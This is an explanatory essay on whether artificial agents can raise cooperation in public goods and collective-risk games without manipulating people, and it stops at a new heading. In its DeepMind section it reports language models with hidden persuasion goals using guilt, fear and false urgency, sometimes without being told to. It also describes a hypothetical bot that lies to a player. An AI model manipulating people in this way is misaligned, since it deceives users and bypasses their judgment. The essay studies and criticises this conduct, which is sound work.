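# Can artificial agents stabilize human cooperation in social dilemmas without becoming manipulative?

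## What is a social dilemma, and why does cooperation in one decline?

A social dilemma is a situation where each person does better by not cooperating, yet everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. Overfishing, tax evasion and slow cuts to greenhouse gas emissions all have this structure, because people who don't cooperate avoid the sacrifice and still benefit when others do. Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas with games played for real money, which let them set the incentives and observe behavior over repeated rounds. Groups usually start out fairly cooperative, but cooperation declines as the rounds go on. Researchers have therefore added artificial agents to these games, from simple fixed rules to language models, to see whether a program can halt the decline. They also need to know whether it can do so while leaving people informed and free to refuse. What the program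 would have to change depends on why cooperation among people declines.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, players choose how much money to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, four players receive 20 tokens each, and each player earns:

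payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

The formula has become a standard, and *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) uses it a quarter-century later.

If all four players give everything, the contributions come to 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the contributions come to 60 and each player earns 24. The fourth player also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44. A player who contributes little or nothing and benefits from what others contribute is called a free-rider.

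The dilemma arises because each token put in the pot returns only 0.4 tokens to the giver, a loss of 0.6, but 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole. A player who cares only about money should therefore give nothing, whatever the others do. Four such players earn 80 tokens between them, when they could have earned 128 by giving everything. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this prediction. Nobody has a selfish reason to give in the last round, so giving in the round before cannot encourage others to give in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

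*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) summarizes a survey of twelve experiments in which players contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of what they had in the first rounds. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Even so, cooperation "rarely disappears altogether", according to *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020).

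### Thresholds and shared resources

The pot in a public goods game grows smoothly with every token, so the game is a poor model of dangerous climate change, where the aim is to prevent a large loss. Milinski and colleagues devised the collective-risk game in 2008 to model this kind of problem. Six players start with 40 euros each and give 0, 2 or 4 euros in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120 euros, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they know from the start. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, used the same numbers with a 90 percent risk.

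A player who gives a fair share, 2 euros a round, ends with 20 euros if the others do likewise. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three levels of risk:

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Average earnings if nobody gives | Earnings if all give a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 euros | 20 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
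| 10% | 36 euros | 20 euros | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10 percent are unsurprising, since refusing paid better on average for the group as well as for the individual. At 50 percent, giving and refusing paid the same on average. The important result is at 90 percent, where half the groups still failed even though giving was worth five times as much as everyone refusing.

The temptation to free-ride is weaker here than in the public goods game. A player whose last 20 euros decide whether the group reaches the target does better to pay them and keep 20 for certain than to hold on to 40 with a nine-in-ten chance of losing everything. The difficulty is largely in trusting the others to bring the group that close. But the temptation returns in full when players do not know where the target lies. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments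 in which the fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action almost certain, while uncertainty about its location caused cooperation to collapse. Since nobody knows exactly where dangerous climate thresholds lie, success in a collective-risk game with an announced target probably overstates how well any method of raising contributions works.

In a common-pool game, players draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery or a supply of groundwater, that survives only if they put enough back. Each player gains by taking more, but if all do so, the resource runs out. Delay is also harmful in these games because overuse in one round leaves less for the next, so a group that cuts back late may have little left to save.

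### Why contributions decline

The most influential explanation starts from how people respond to one another. Before a single public goods game, Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution the other three players might make, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one member of each group, and that member's table determined their actual contribution, so a careless or dishonest entry could cost them money. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to build.

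Thirteen students, about 30 percent, wrote 21 zeros, as a purely selfish player should. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, meaning they contributed more when others did. Another 14 percent matched the others up to about half the endowment, then gave less as others gave more. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) repeated Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

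Cooperation declines because most conditional cooperators do not fully match what others give. Only four of the 22 in Zurich promised to give exactly what the others gave, and only 12 percent of the entries in this group's tables were above the others' average. In a repeated game, each player who gives slightly less than the others lowers the average to which everyone responds in the next round.

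Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured how far this goes. Their 140 participants filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, stating in each round what they expected the others to give. Averaged over everyone, the tables came to a simple rule:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

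Suppose every player follows this rule and expects the others to repeat what they gave in the previous round. Starting from 8 tokens, roughly where the real players started, contributions fall to 4.4 in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, then level off near 1.7, even though none of these imaginary players is a free-rider. The real decline was slower because people revised their expectations only partly after each round and gave somewhat more than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulation, which used the measured tables and the way players formed their expectations, closely followed the actual averages. When they replaced the players with perfect matchers, contributions stayed where they began. Removing free-riders would therefore slow the decline but not stop it.

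In a rival account, players give at first because they misunderstand the game and stop as they learn that giving loses money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two explanations by varying what 616 participants in Lausanne saw after each round. Players who understand the payoffs and know what others gave can work out their own earnings, so showing them those earnings should change little. But contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw only their own earnings than among those who saw only what others had given. Information about what others gave had little or no effect.

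Researchers dispute how many players are confused. Wang and colleagues made participants pass a quiz before playing and then counted at most 4 percent who misunderstood. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of Wang's two studies, 74 percent still got a further question about the incentives wrong after passing that quiz. An older result by Andreoni, which Fischbacher and Gächter cite, counts against the confusion explanation. Contributions recover when an experimenter restarts a game, yet players who had simply learned that giving is a mistake should not make it again. Both processes are probably at work, but nobody has settled how much each contributes.

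If people are generous early on partly because they misunderstand the game, a program that explains it honestly may lower contributions, and designers who want high contributions have a reason to leave people confused.

### What helps when all the players are human

The best-known remedy is a sanction, a penalty for contributing too little. After every round, Fehr and Gächter showed players each contribution and let them pay to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. When the same four people played together for ten rounds, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without it. The threat of punishment gives free-riders a reason to contribute, so conditional cooperators have no reason to cut back.

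An intervention can do three separate things. It can raise contributions, so that people give more at some point than they otherwise would. It can stabilize them by preventing the usual decline over repeated rounds. And it can build a habit of cooperating that lasts after the intervention ends. A method that added three tokens to every round but left the downward slope unchanged would raise contributions without stabilizing them. Punishment both raised and stabilized contributions, even among strangers. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, contributions held at around 12 tokens with punishment and sank to about 2 without it. But contributions dropped at once when the experimenters removed the option to punish, so the players had not acquired a habit of cooperating without it.

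Punishment can raise contributions and still reduce what people earn after costs, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In Fehr and Gächter's first round, groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were ahead from the fourth round and finished about 20 percent ahead, while reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to break even. A shorter experiment would have shown higher contributions but lower earnings.

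That turns out to be common. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran games with 7,100 participants under 360 combinations of group size, length, payoffs and other conditions. Punishment raised the average contribution from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and 1 is what it earns if everyone gives everything. A second round of experiments showed a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68. The effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent in some settings to a loss of 44 percent in others. People predicted these differences poorly. Of the 553 who tried, 53 of them academics, none did better than the statistical model that Alsobay and colleagues had fitted to their earlier data.

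Whether players could talk was the best predictor. Punishment was more beneficial when players had a chat window, and longer games improved its results only when they had one. Talking probably lets a group agree on what it expects and whom it will punish, though the experiment didn't test that explanation directly. Communication also helps in the collective-risk game. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Determined free-riders didn't respond to these messages, and the gain came from cooperative players, who kept investing when the group had fallen behind.

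Leading by example relies on the same willingness to respond. The average rule from Fischbacher and Gächter gives a rough estimate of its effect. If one player gives all 20 tokens in every round and the other three follow the rule, those three settle at giving about 5.3 tokens each instead of 1.7. They earn about 29 tokens a round, while the leader earns about 14 and could have had 20 by keeping everything. An example can thus keep contributions above the level they usually fall to, but a human leader who earns this little is unlikely to keep giving everything for long. Early giving may matter more when a group has a target to reach. Domingos and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment among people, with an uncertain number of rounds, the successful groups gave early and responded to each other's contributions.

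### Where an artificial agent can act

An artificial agent, meaning any program that takes part in or intervenes in the game, can act at several points in this process. As an adviser, it makes no moves of its own but can tell players what others have given or what the group stands to gain. This information is directly relevant to conditional cooperators, who respond to what they expect of others. An adviser can also try to persuade players by arguing for a particular contribution.

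An artificial player takes part in the game and can set an example with its own contributions. It can keep contributing even when it loses money, although someone has to fund its losses.

Other programs change the conditions of the game. A planner can change who interacts with whom, so that cooperators meet each other and free-riders lose access to them. It can also sanction people who give too little, with the same risk that the costs cancel out the gains. A delegate plays in a person's place, using a strategy the person chose or programmed beforehand. If that strategy is fixed, the person can't respond to a disappointing round by giving less.

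## When does influence on a person's contribution become manipulation?

An artificial agent can raise a person's contribution by honest or dishonest means, and the size of the contribution doesn't show which it used. In the four-player public goods game, suppose each player starts with 20 tokens, and in the last round all four gave 5 and earned 23. A designer then programs a chatbot to get one player, Anna, to give 8. If the others still give 5, Anna's earnings fall to 21.2 and the others earn 24.2 each. If all four give 8, everyone earns 24.8.

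The bot could tell Anna exactly that. It could also lie to her about what the others gave, make her feel guilty, preset the slider on her screen to 8, or fine her for giving less. Any of these might lead her to give the same three extra tokens.

### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means trying to get people to choose differently by changing the setting in which they choose, without forcing them.

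| Kind of influence | How it works | What the bot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons the person can evaluate | Show Anna her earnings if she alone gives 8 and if everyone does |
| Nudging | Changes how the choice looks, but leaves the options open | Start the slider at 8 |
| Manipulation | Deceives the person or gets round their judgment | Tell Anna the others gave 8 when they gave 5 |
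| Coercion | Limits the options until only one is reasonable | Fine anyone who gives less than 8 by 5 tokens |

The fine counts as coercion because Anna saves at most 4.8 tokens by giving nothing instead of 8, so a player who cares about money has only one sensible choice. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them. Because the fine is open, Anna can object to it or to whoever set it, which she couldn't do with a lie she hadn't noticed.

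Nudges are harder to classify. Susser and colleagues think some are manipulative, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits or helps correct a weakness in people's decision-making. For example, a nutrition label makes people think, while a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level relies on their not thinking. By that standard, a slider that starts at 8 is suspect because it works on players who don't bother to move it, but a display of Anna's earnings at each setting is not suspect.

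The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the boundary between manipulation and legitimate persuasion as contested. Philosophers have proposed several ways to draw it, and each of the leading proposals misclassifies some version of Anna's bot.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone decides, and the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The lie about the other players fits this definition well, and the slider plausibly does too. The definition also explains why people feel tricked when they find out.

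But some manipulation is open. The bot could announce that it will make Anna feel guilty until she gives 8, then tell her every round that she is letting three people down. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses cases like this to argue against the hidden-influence view. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that such people are trying and failing to hide what they are doing, and that once the target notices, she factors that knowledge into an ordinary decision. That reply doesn't fit a bot that declares its method at the start, and a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it.

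The hidden-influence view does have one advantage, which Klenk acknowledges. Requiring manipulation to be hidden separates it from both coercion and influence that a person knowingly and willingly accepts. If Anna knows what the bot is doing and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, the case starts to look like coercion.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The bot violates the first standard if it lies, and the third if it makes Anna feel guilty for giving 5 when everyone else gave 5 too. If the others had given 15 each, some guilt might be fitting, and a bot that pointed out the difference might not be manipulating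 her. The account is useful in social dilemmas because the fairness of an appeal often depends on what the other players did. Noggle surveys the wider debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026).

Nagging is the difficult case here. If the bot truthfully asks Anna for 8 tokens every ten seconds until she gives in to make it stop, she believes nothing false, and her irritation is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such pressure, arguing that it gets people to act against their better judgment, which is itself a mistake. But giving 8 costs Anna only 1.8 tokens more than giving 5. If she thinks it is worth losing that much to end the requests, she has made no mistake, and the bot still seems to have manipulated her.

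Both accounts are also awkward to apply when no human intention lies behind a message. A designer might have the bot try a thousand messages and keep whichever raised contributions the most. That message could be a guilt trip that no person chose. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as purposeful influence that is indifferent to whether it shows people reasons. The purpose can be a function of the program rather than anyone's intention. A system that recommends videos to keep people watching counts as manipulative under this definition, because it doesn't select videos based on whether viewers have a reason to watch them.

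Klenk's account is harder to accept when the most effective message is the honest table of earnings. On his view the bot still manipulates Anna, like a politician who uses good arguments only because they win votes. Yet she reads the same words that a scrupulous adviser would have given her, and she can check them and decide for herself, so it is hard to see how the bot has wronged her. Klenk admits that the account could label too many AI systems manipulative. It may be most useful as a warning about training, because a bot rewarded only for contributions will drop the honest message as soon as a dishonest one works better.

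None of the three accounts covers every case, and some philosophers have concluded that no definition can, because "manipulation" refers to a loose family of tactics. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether that feature is really objectionable. A working definition is enough to judge Anna's bot: manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh.

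### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on measuring manipulation by language models, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It distinguishes process harm, which occurs whenever a model tries to manipulate someone, even unsuccessfully, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person changes their mind or behavior and is worse off for it. European AI law concentrates on outcome harm, but a developer testing a model before release can observe process harm more reliably.

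The group ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. A third then read cards that favored one side. The rest discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive people or invent facts in the other half. Participants then gave their opinion again and could spend part of a cash bonus on it.

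A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the persuading model had instructions to use them and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations with another model as the participant. The rates were then 64.5 and 22.3 percent, but only 1.9 percent when the persuading model was instead instructed simply to help the participant decide. So a goal of persuading someone was enough to produce manipulative tactics without any request for them. The exact rates are rough because the model that counted the tactics was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but matched human raters only 57 percent of the time on a harder set.

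The model changed far more opinions than the cards did in policy and finance. In health, it did better than the cards only when it had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Among people who began on the opposite side, these shares switched to the side that the cards or the model favored:

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
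| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance the two versions of the model did about equally well, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in the policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change of opinion, while attacks on other groups and doubts about other sources of information were associated with more, but these correlations don't show what caused the change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot, then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. The scores were also almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. Only a rating of overall persuasiveness was related to it, and weakly. How much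 a bot raises contributions, if at all, is therefore poor evidence of whether it tried to manipulate anyone.

The donation result is the closest to a contribution game. In the policy experiments, participants could give part of their bonus to a nonprofit that shared their final opinion. About 12 percent of those who read cards donated, compared with 15 percent of those who talked to either version of the model, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' opinions were easier to change than their willingness to give to a common cause. In finance, where participants could stake the bonus on their own investment, the share who did so rose from 52 percent with cards to 60 and 62 percent with the two versions of the model.

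The experiments can't show how much the secrecy of the goal contributed, because nobody talked to a model that stated its goal. A conversation also differs from a set of cards in many ways besides manipulation. For example, people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate honest from manipulative influence.

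### Does a good end excuse manipulation?

A bot that tricks players in a social dilemma into contributing may wrong them, even though they all earn more when everyone contributes.

The lie's effect on payoffs is already a problem. If it works only on Anna, she loses 1.8 tokens and the other three gain 3.6 between them, so the group gains at her expense. She would also find out quickly, because if she gives 8 and believes the others did too, she expects to earn 24.8, but her screen will show 21.2.

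The objection is stronger if the bot deceives all four players at once and each ends up with 24.8 instead of 23. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports few, if any, defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. People who disagree about nudges don't consider the matter settled just because a nudge benefits those it steers. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you for your own happiness still imposes a goal on you, because you didn't get to decide whether or how to pursue it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, likewise holds that influence toward a desirable goal is still ethically problematic if it bypasses reasoning or consent. Shen and colleagues note that steering someone away from a considered choice can be good for society and still paternalistic toward that person. Anna may have had reasons for giving 5, such as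 needing the money or not trusting the others to keep giving.

Anna made the choice herself and was free to refuse, but that doesn't clear the bot of manipulation if a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous. Some philosophers think this is possible, and *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues for it in reply to Susser and colleagues. Anna was free to give 5, but she had false information about what would happen if she gave 8.

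Still, the objection is partly right. Most philosophers think the consequences can sometimes justify manipulation. The usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Susser and colleagues also allow that a greater benefit can justify a manipulative nudge. On this view, though, the benefit outweighs the wrong without cancelling it, so manipulation is unjustified wherever an honest method would work. That condition is hard to meet in a social dilemma, because honest methods exist, such as letting the players talk to each other. Anyone defending a deceptive bot would first have to show that such methods had failed.

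Consent in advance makes a bigger difference. Suppose Anna decides before the game to give 8 every round, knows she will be tempted to stop, and asks the bot to hold her to it by any means. If the bot later uses guilt to keep her giving, it is at least serving her own goal. An honest reminder would still be better if it worked.

### Is all designed influence manipulative?

The opposite objection is that no bot can avoid manipulating people. Whoever writes its messages has to choose which facts to include, and a slider needs a starting position. If every design pushes people in some direction, the honest bot may seem to differ from the lying one only in being more polite.

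The fact that some steering is unavoidable doesn't make all steering manipulative, nor does it make deliberate steering acceptable, as defenders of nudging often argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival out of the door. The unavoidable bumps are still not assaults. The designer of Anna's screen also has more choice than the objection suggests, and could start the slider at a random point or have her type a number.

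Defining manipulation too broadly also makes the word less useful. Shlomo Cohen's definition includes the small ways in which people put each other at ease, so he concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. Anyone who calls all designed influence manipulative must either accept a similar conclusion or condemn nearly everything people do to affect one another. If they accept it, "manipulative" is no longer a criticism, and they still have to explain why the lie is worse than the table of earnings. Susser and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by pointing out that people can reflect on an influence they know about and allow for it when they decide. Anna can still do that if the bot tells her what it is for and shows her figures she can check.

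### Five questions to ask of any method

We can ask whether any artificial agent in a social dilemma has the features that separate the acceptable versions of Anna's bot from the others.

1. Do people know that the agent is artificial? Conditional cooperators decide what to give partly from what they think other people will give. A bot that passes for a person misleads them about this even if every word it writes is true, and the same goes for researchers who secretly post AI-written comments on a forum such as Reddit.

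2. Do they know its aim? Hidden aims are the core of the hidden-influence account, and they matter in practice. When Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, showed people a chatbot's tactics and hidden goal during the conversation, their beliefs moved 78 percent less toward that goal.

3. Does it say only true things, and give reasons that people can weigh? This covers Noggle's false beliefs and unearned guilt. It also covers selective truth. A bot that tells Anna she will earn 24.8 if everyone gives 8, and leaves out the 21.2 she will earn if only she does, has said nothing false and has still misled her.

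4. Can they refuse at little cost? Fines fail here, and so does nagging, which neither the hidden-influence account nor Noggle's handles well.

5. Did they have a say in the aim? A bot can be honest and easy to ignore and still serve a goal that somebody else picked for the players. Agreement beforehand is what distinguishes a rule that a group adopts from one that an outsider imposes on it.

Disclosure means telling people that an agent is artificial, what it is trying to achieve and how it works. It answers the first two questions and makes the third easier to check, but it does not help answer the last two.

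A "no" to any of the first three questions suggests deception, or at least that the agent is bypassing people's judgment. A "no" to the fourth suggests pressure or coercion, and a "no" to the fifth suggests paternalism. An openly announced fine can pass the first three questions and fail the fourth, but it may still be legitimate if the players voted for it. The lie about what the others gave fails the third question however the players voted, unless they agreed beforehand that the bot could lie to them.

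## Does information from an artificial adviser raise contributions?

The least intrusive artificial agent is an adviser that gives players true information and then leaves them alone. If that kept contributions up, more forceful methods would be unnecessary. But the few experiments that come close to testing it have produced weak results, and there are good reasons to expect some true information to lower contributions.

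### A bot that explains the game

The most direct test comes from Renoux, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*. In their Pest Control Game, five farmers share a grid with a pest that starts in one corner. Each farmer has 5 coins at the start and receives 5 more at the end of every year, for 15 years. Each year they decide how much to pay into a common fund. If they pay c coins between them, then:

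chance of stopping the pest that year = kc / (1 + kc), with k = 0.2

The constant k sets how easily money controls the pest. Renoux and colleagues chose 0.2 after running simulations. At higher values too many farmers could free-ride safely, and at lower values the pest would spread even if everyone paid a lot.

If all five farmers pay 3 coins each, the fund holds 15 coins and the chance of stopping the pest is 75 percent. If they fail to stop it, the pest moves to a neighboring square, and a farmer whose land it reaches loses all their savings and leaves the game. Farmers who survive receive a bonus of 2 pence per coin. Free-riding is tempting because each extra coin helps less than the one before. When the other four pay 3 coins each, a farmer who pays nothing keeps 3 coins and lowers the chance of stopping the pest only from 75 to 71 percent.

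Pat the Bot, a simple animated figure with no farm of its own, gave a short message after six of the 15 years. Some participants got messages explaining the dilemma, for example that larger contributions make the pest less likely to spread, or that losing a farmer leaves the others with more to pay. Others got messages about the consequences of different strategies, which included the risk if everyone paid 3 coins, the average contribution so far, and the fact that a player's payment affects both the risk and the player's own bonus. Another group got a mixture, and a control group never saw the bot.

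Koessler and colleagues had found that both kinds of talk improved cooperation when people used them with each other. Renoux and colleagues therefore expected both to work for the bot, with consequences helping more than explanations and the mixture helping most. Among the 265 participants in the final sample, the order was different:

| What the bot did | Players | Coins left at the end | Average paid in the six rounds after a message | Average paid in the other nine rounds |
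|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never appeared | 51 | 35.7 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Explained the dilemma | 76 | 30.5 | 3.62 | 3.09 |
| Spelled out consequences | 53 | 36.9 | 3.13 | 2.71 |
| Did some of both | 85 | 32.5 | 3.37 | 3.03 |

(The last column follows from the two before it, because each participant received 80 coins over the game. For the control group, the six rounds are the ones in which the others had just read a message.)

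Right after a message, players who got explanations paid 0.40 coins more than the control group. They also finished with about 5 fewer coins (worth 10 pence), but final savings did not differ significantly between the four groups. Renoux and colleagues concluded that the effect was short-lived, but their averages don't really show it wearing off, since the same players still paid 0.31 coins more in the other nine rounds. The experiment may have been too small to tell whether a difference of that size over the whole game was real.

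Even the short-term effect is less certain than it looks. The test statistics are far too large for a comparison between 127 people. They make sense only if the test treated each participant's six choices as coming from six different people, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

The exclusions may also have made the groups differ in more than the messages they read. Renoux and colleagues tested people's understanding of the rules after the game and excluded 75 who had misunderstood them. This left 161 people in the two groups whose messages included explanations and 104 in the other two, a gap that random assignment alone would rarely produce. The explanations may have helped some people pass the test.

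The evidence that spelling out consequences made people more selfish is weaker still. Players who got only messages about consequences paid slightly less than the control group, but the difference was not significant. The claim depends mainly on a follow-up analysis that tested each of the twelve messages separately. Players who had read one message, that their payment affects both their bonus and the risk, finished with more savings than players who hadn't. Chance would produce a difference that large in about one test in 25, and there were twelve tests. Another message with almost the same meaning had no significant effect. The players who hadn't read the first message also included everyone who got only explanations, the most generous group in the experiment.

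### What the scripted game leaves open

The other four farmers were programs that paid about 3 coins a year on average, but Renoux and colleagues told participants that these farmers were people. The pest also followed a script, so the participant's farm always survived and no payment could change the outcome. Participants learned this only at the end. Those who had guessed that the others were programs saved about as much as those who hadn't.

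The script may have undermined the bot's advice. One message gave the risk of the pest spreading as 25 percent if every farmer paid 3 coins, which implies about four spreads in 15 years, but the pest spread eight times. A player who paid a fair share and still saw the pest keep spreading had some reason to doubt the bot, or to doubt that paying helped.

Because the other farmers didn't respond to what the participant paid, the experiment can't show what happens when a message reaches a whole group. Conditional cooperators would respond to each other's higher contributions, which would multiply a small effect. Under the average rule that Fischbacher and Gächter measured, a message that made everyone give one extra token each round would double the level at which contributions settle, from 1.7 to 3.4 tokens. But contributions that started at 8 tokens would still fall by more than half, so the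 message would not stabilize them.

### Why true information can lower contributions

Although Pat's messages are poor evidence that information backfires, there is a simple reason to expect that it sometimes will. If an adviser showed Anna, the player in the earlier example, all of her relevant earnings, she would see this:

| Anna gives | She earns if the others give 5 each | She earns if the others give 8 each |
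|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| 8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |

The table shows that all four players do better when each contributes 8 tokens than when each contributes 5, but its top row also shows how well free-riding pays. An adviser that fully explains the benefit of higher contributions also makes the payoff from free-riding easier to find.

The table might lead Anna to give more if she had overlooked how much the group could gain, but if she was giving because she thought it would earn her money, the table removes her reason. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's finding that contributions fell faster when players saw only their own earnings is better evidence for this than anything in the Pest Control Game. Renoux and colleagues excluded 75 people for misunderstanding the rules, and a clear explanation would probably have changed those people's contributions the most, whether up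 or down.

People may also ask for this kind of information themselves. A registered trial, *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, is designed to compare how people play with and without AI assistance. All participants first play a public goods game, a sharing game and a trust game without AI. Some then repeat the games without AI, and the rest repeat them with it. The trial needs the group that never uses AI because contributions could change the second time even without an assistant.

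Information about what other players do works differently, because it can change what a conditional cooperator expects without drawing attention to the gains from free-riding. But it can raise or lower contributions. Suppose the others gave 5 tokens on average. Under Fischbacher and Gächter's rule, a player who expected 2 and learns the truth will raise their contribution from 1.8 to 3.1 tokens, while a player who expected 8 will cut theirs from 4.4 to 3.1. In a group whose contributions are already falling, people who get accurate information are likely to learn that others gave less than they expected. Pat's two messages about average contributions had no significant effect, perhaps because the programs were contributing about as much as participants already were.

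An adviser could also tell people what others approve of. If it could truthfully tell Anna that most players think everyone should give at least 8, she would have a reason to give 8 that doesn't depend on her earnings. Even if the others had been giving less, she might take their view as a sign that they would be willing to give more. Pat never said anything of this kind. Renoux and colleagues considered 3 coins a fair contribution, but the bot mentioned that figure only when it described the risk. They suspect that the messages about consequences were ineffective or harmful because they talked about gains without mentioning norms. Their experiment can't confirm this because no group got messages about norms. Outside the laboratory, comparisons with neighbors on energy bills use both kinds of information.

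### Private advice and shared expectations

Advice shown to Anna privately may also fail because she doesn't know whether the others have read the same advice, whether they believed it, or whether they expect her to follow it. Even if the bot convinces her that the group would do better if everyone gave 8, this uncertainty leaves her little reason to give more if she is a conditional cooperator. When people talk in a group, everyone hears the same things and can see who agrees.

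That difference may explain why the same kinds of talk worked among Koessler and colleagues' participants but had little effect when they came from Pat. Renoux and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants may have seen the bot as an expert. Earlier work by Brandts, Rott and Solà indicated that explaining the problem helps when the explanation comes from another player but not when it comes from an expert.

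Public advice should therefore raise contributions more than private advice, though how much more depends on the game. In the collective-risk game with a 90 percent risk, where the main difficulty is trusting others to contribute, advice that makes everyone expect the others to give their fair share could be enough. In the public goods game, a player earns more by free-riding even when they trust the others completely, so shared expectations help only to the extent that people want to contribute when others do.

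*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that joined a group's conversation and wrote messages everyone could read. In groups of three, 879 participants divided a total of $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, each member proposed a split among three of the charities, the group discussed it by text for five minutes, and each member then proposed a split again. Participants knew that groups that agreed more closely would have more influence over where the money went.

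Parisi and colleagues ran two experiments. The first, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared discussions without a facilitator with discussions led by one of two versions of Gemini. One version mainly summarized what people had said. The other monitored the discussion for common problems, such as drifting off topic or agreeing before people had really discussed the question, and stepped in when it found one.

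Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either experiment, although the second was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. Nobody in this task could keep the money or benefit by holding back, so it wasn't a social dilemma and the result isn't direct evidence about contributions. It does count against the idea that an adviser can bring people together just by addressing all of them at once. But the participants could already talk to each other, so the facilitator had less to add than it would in a game where players can't communicate.

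### Which facts should an adviser stress?

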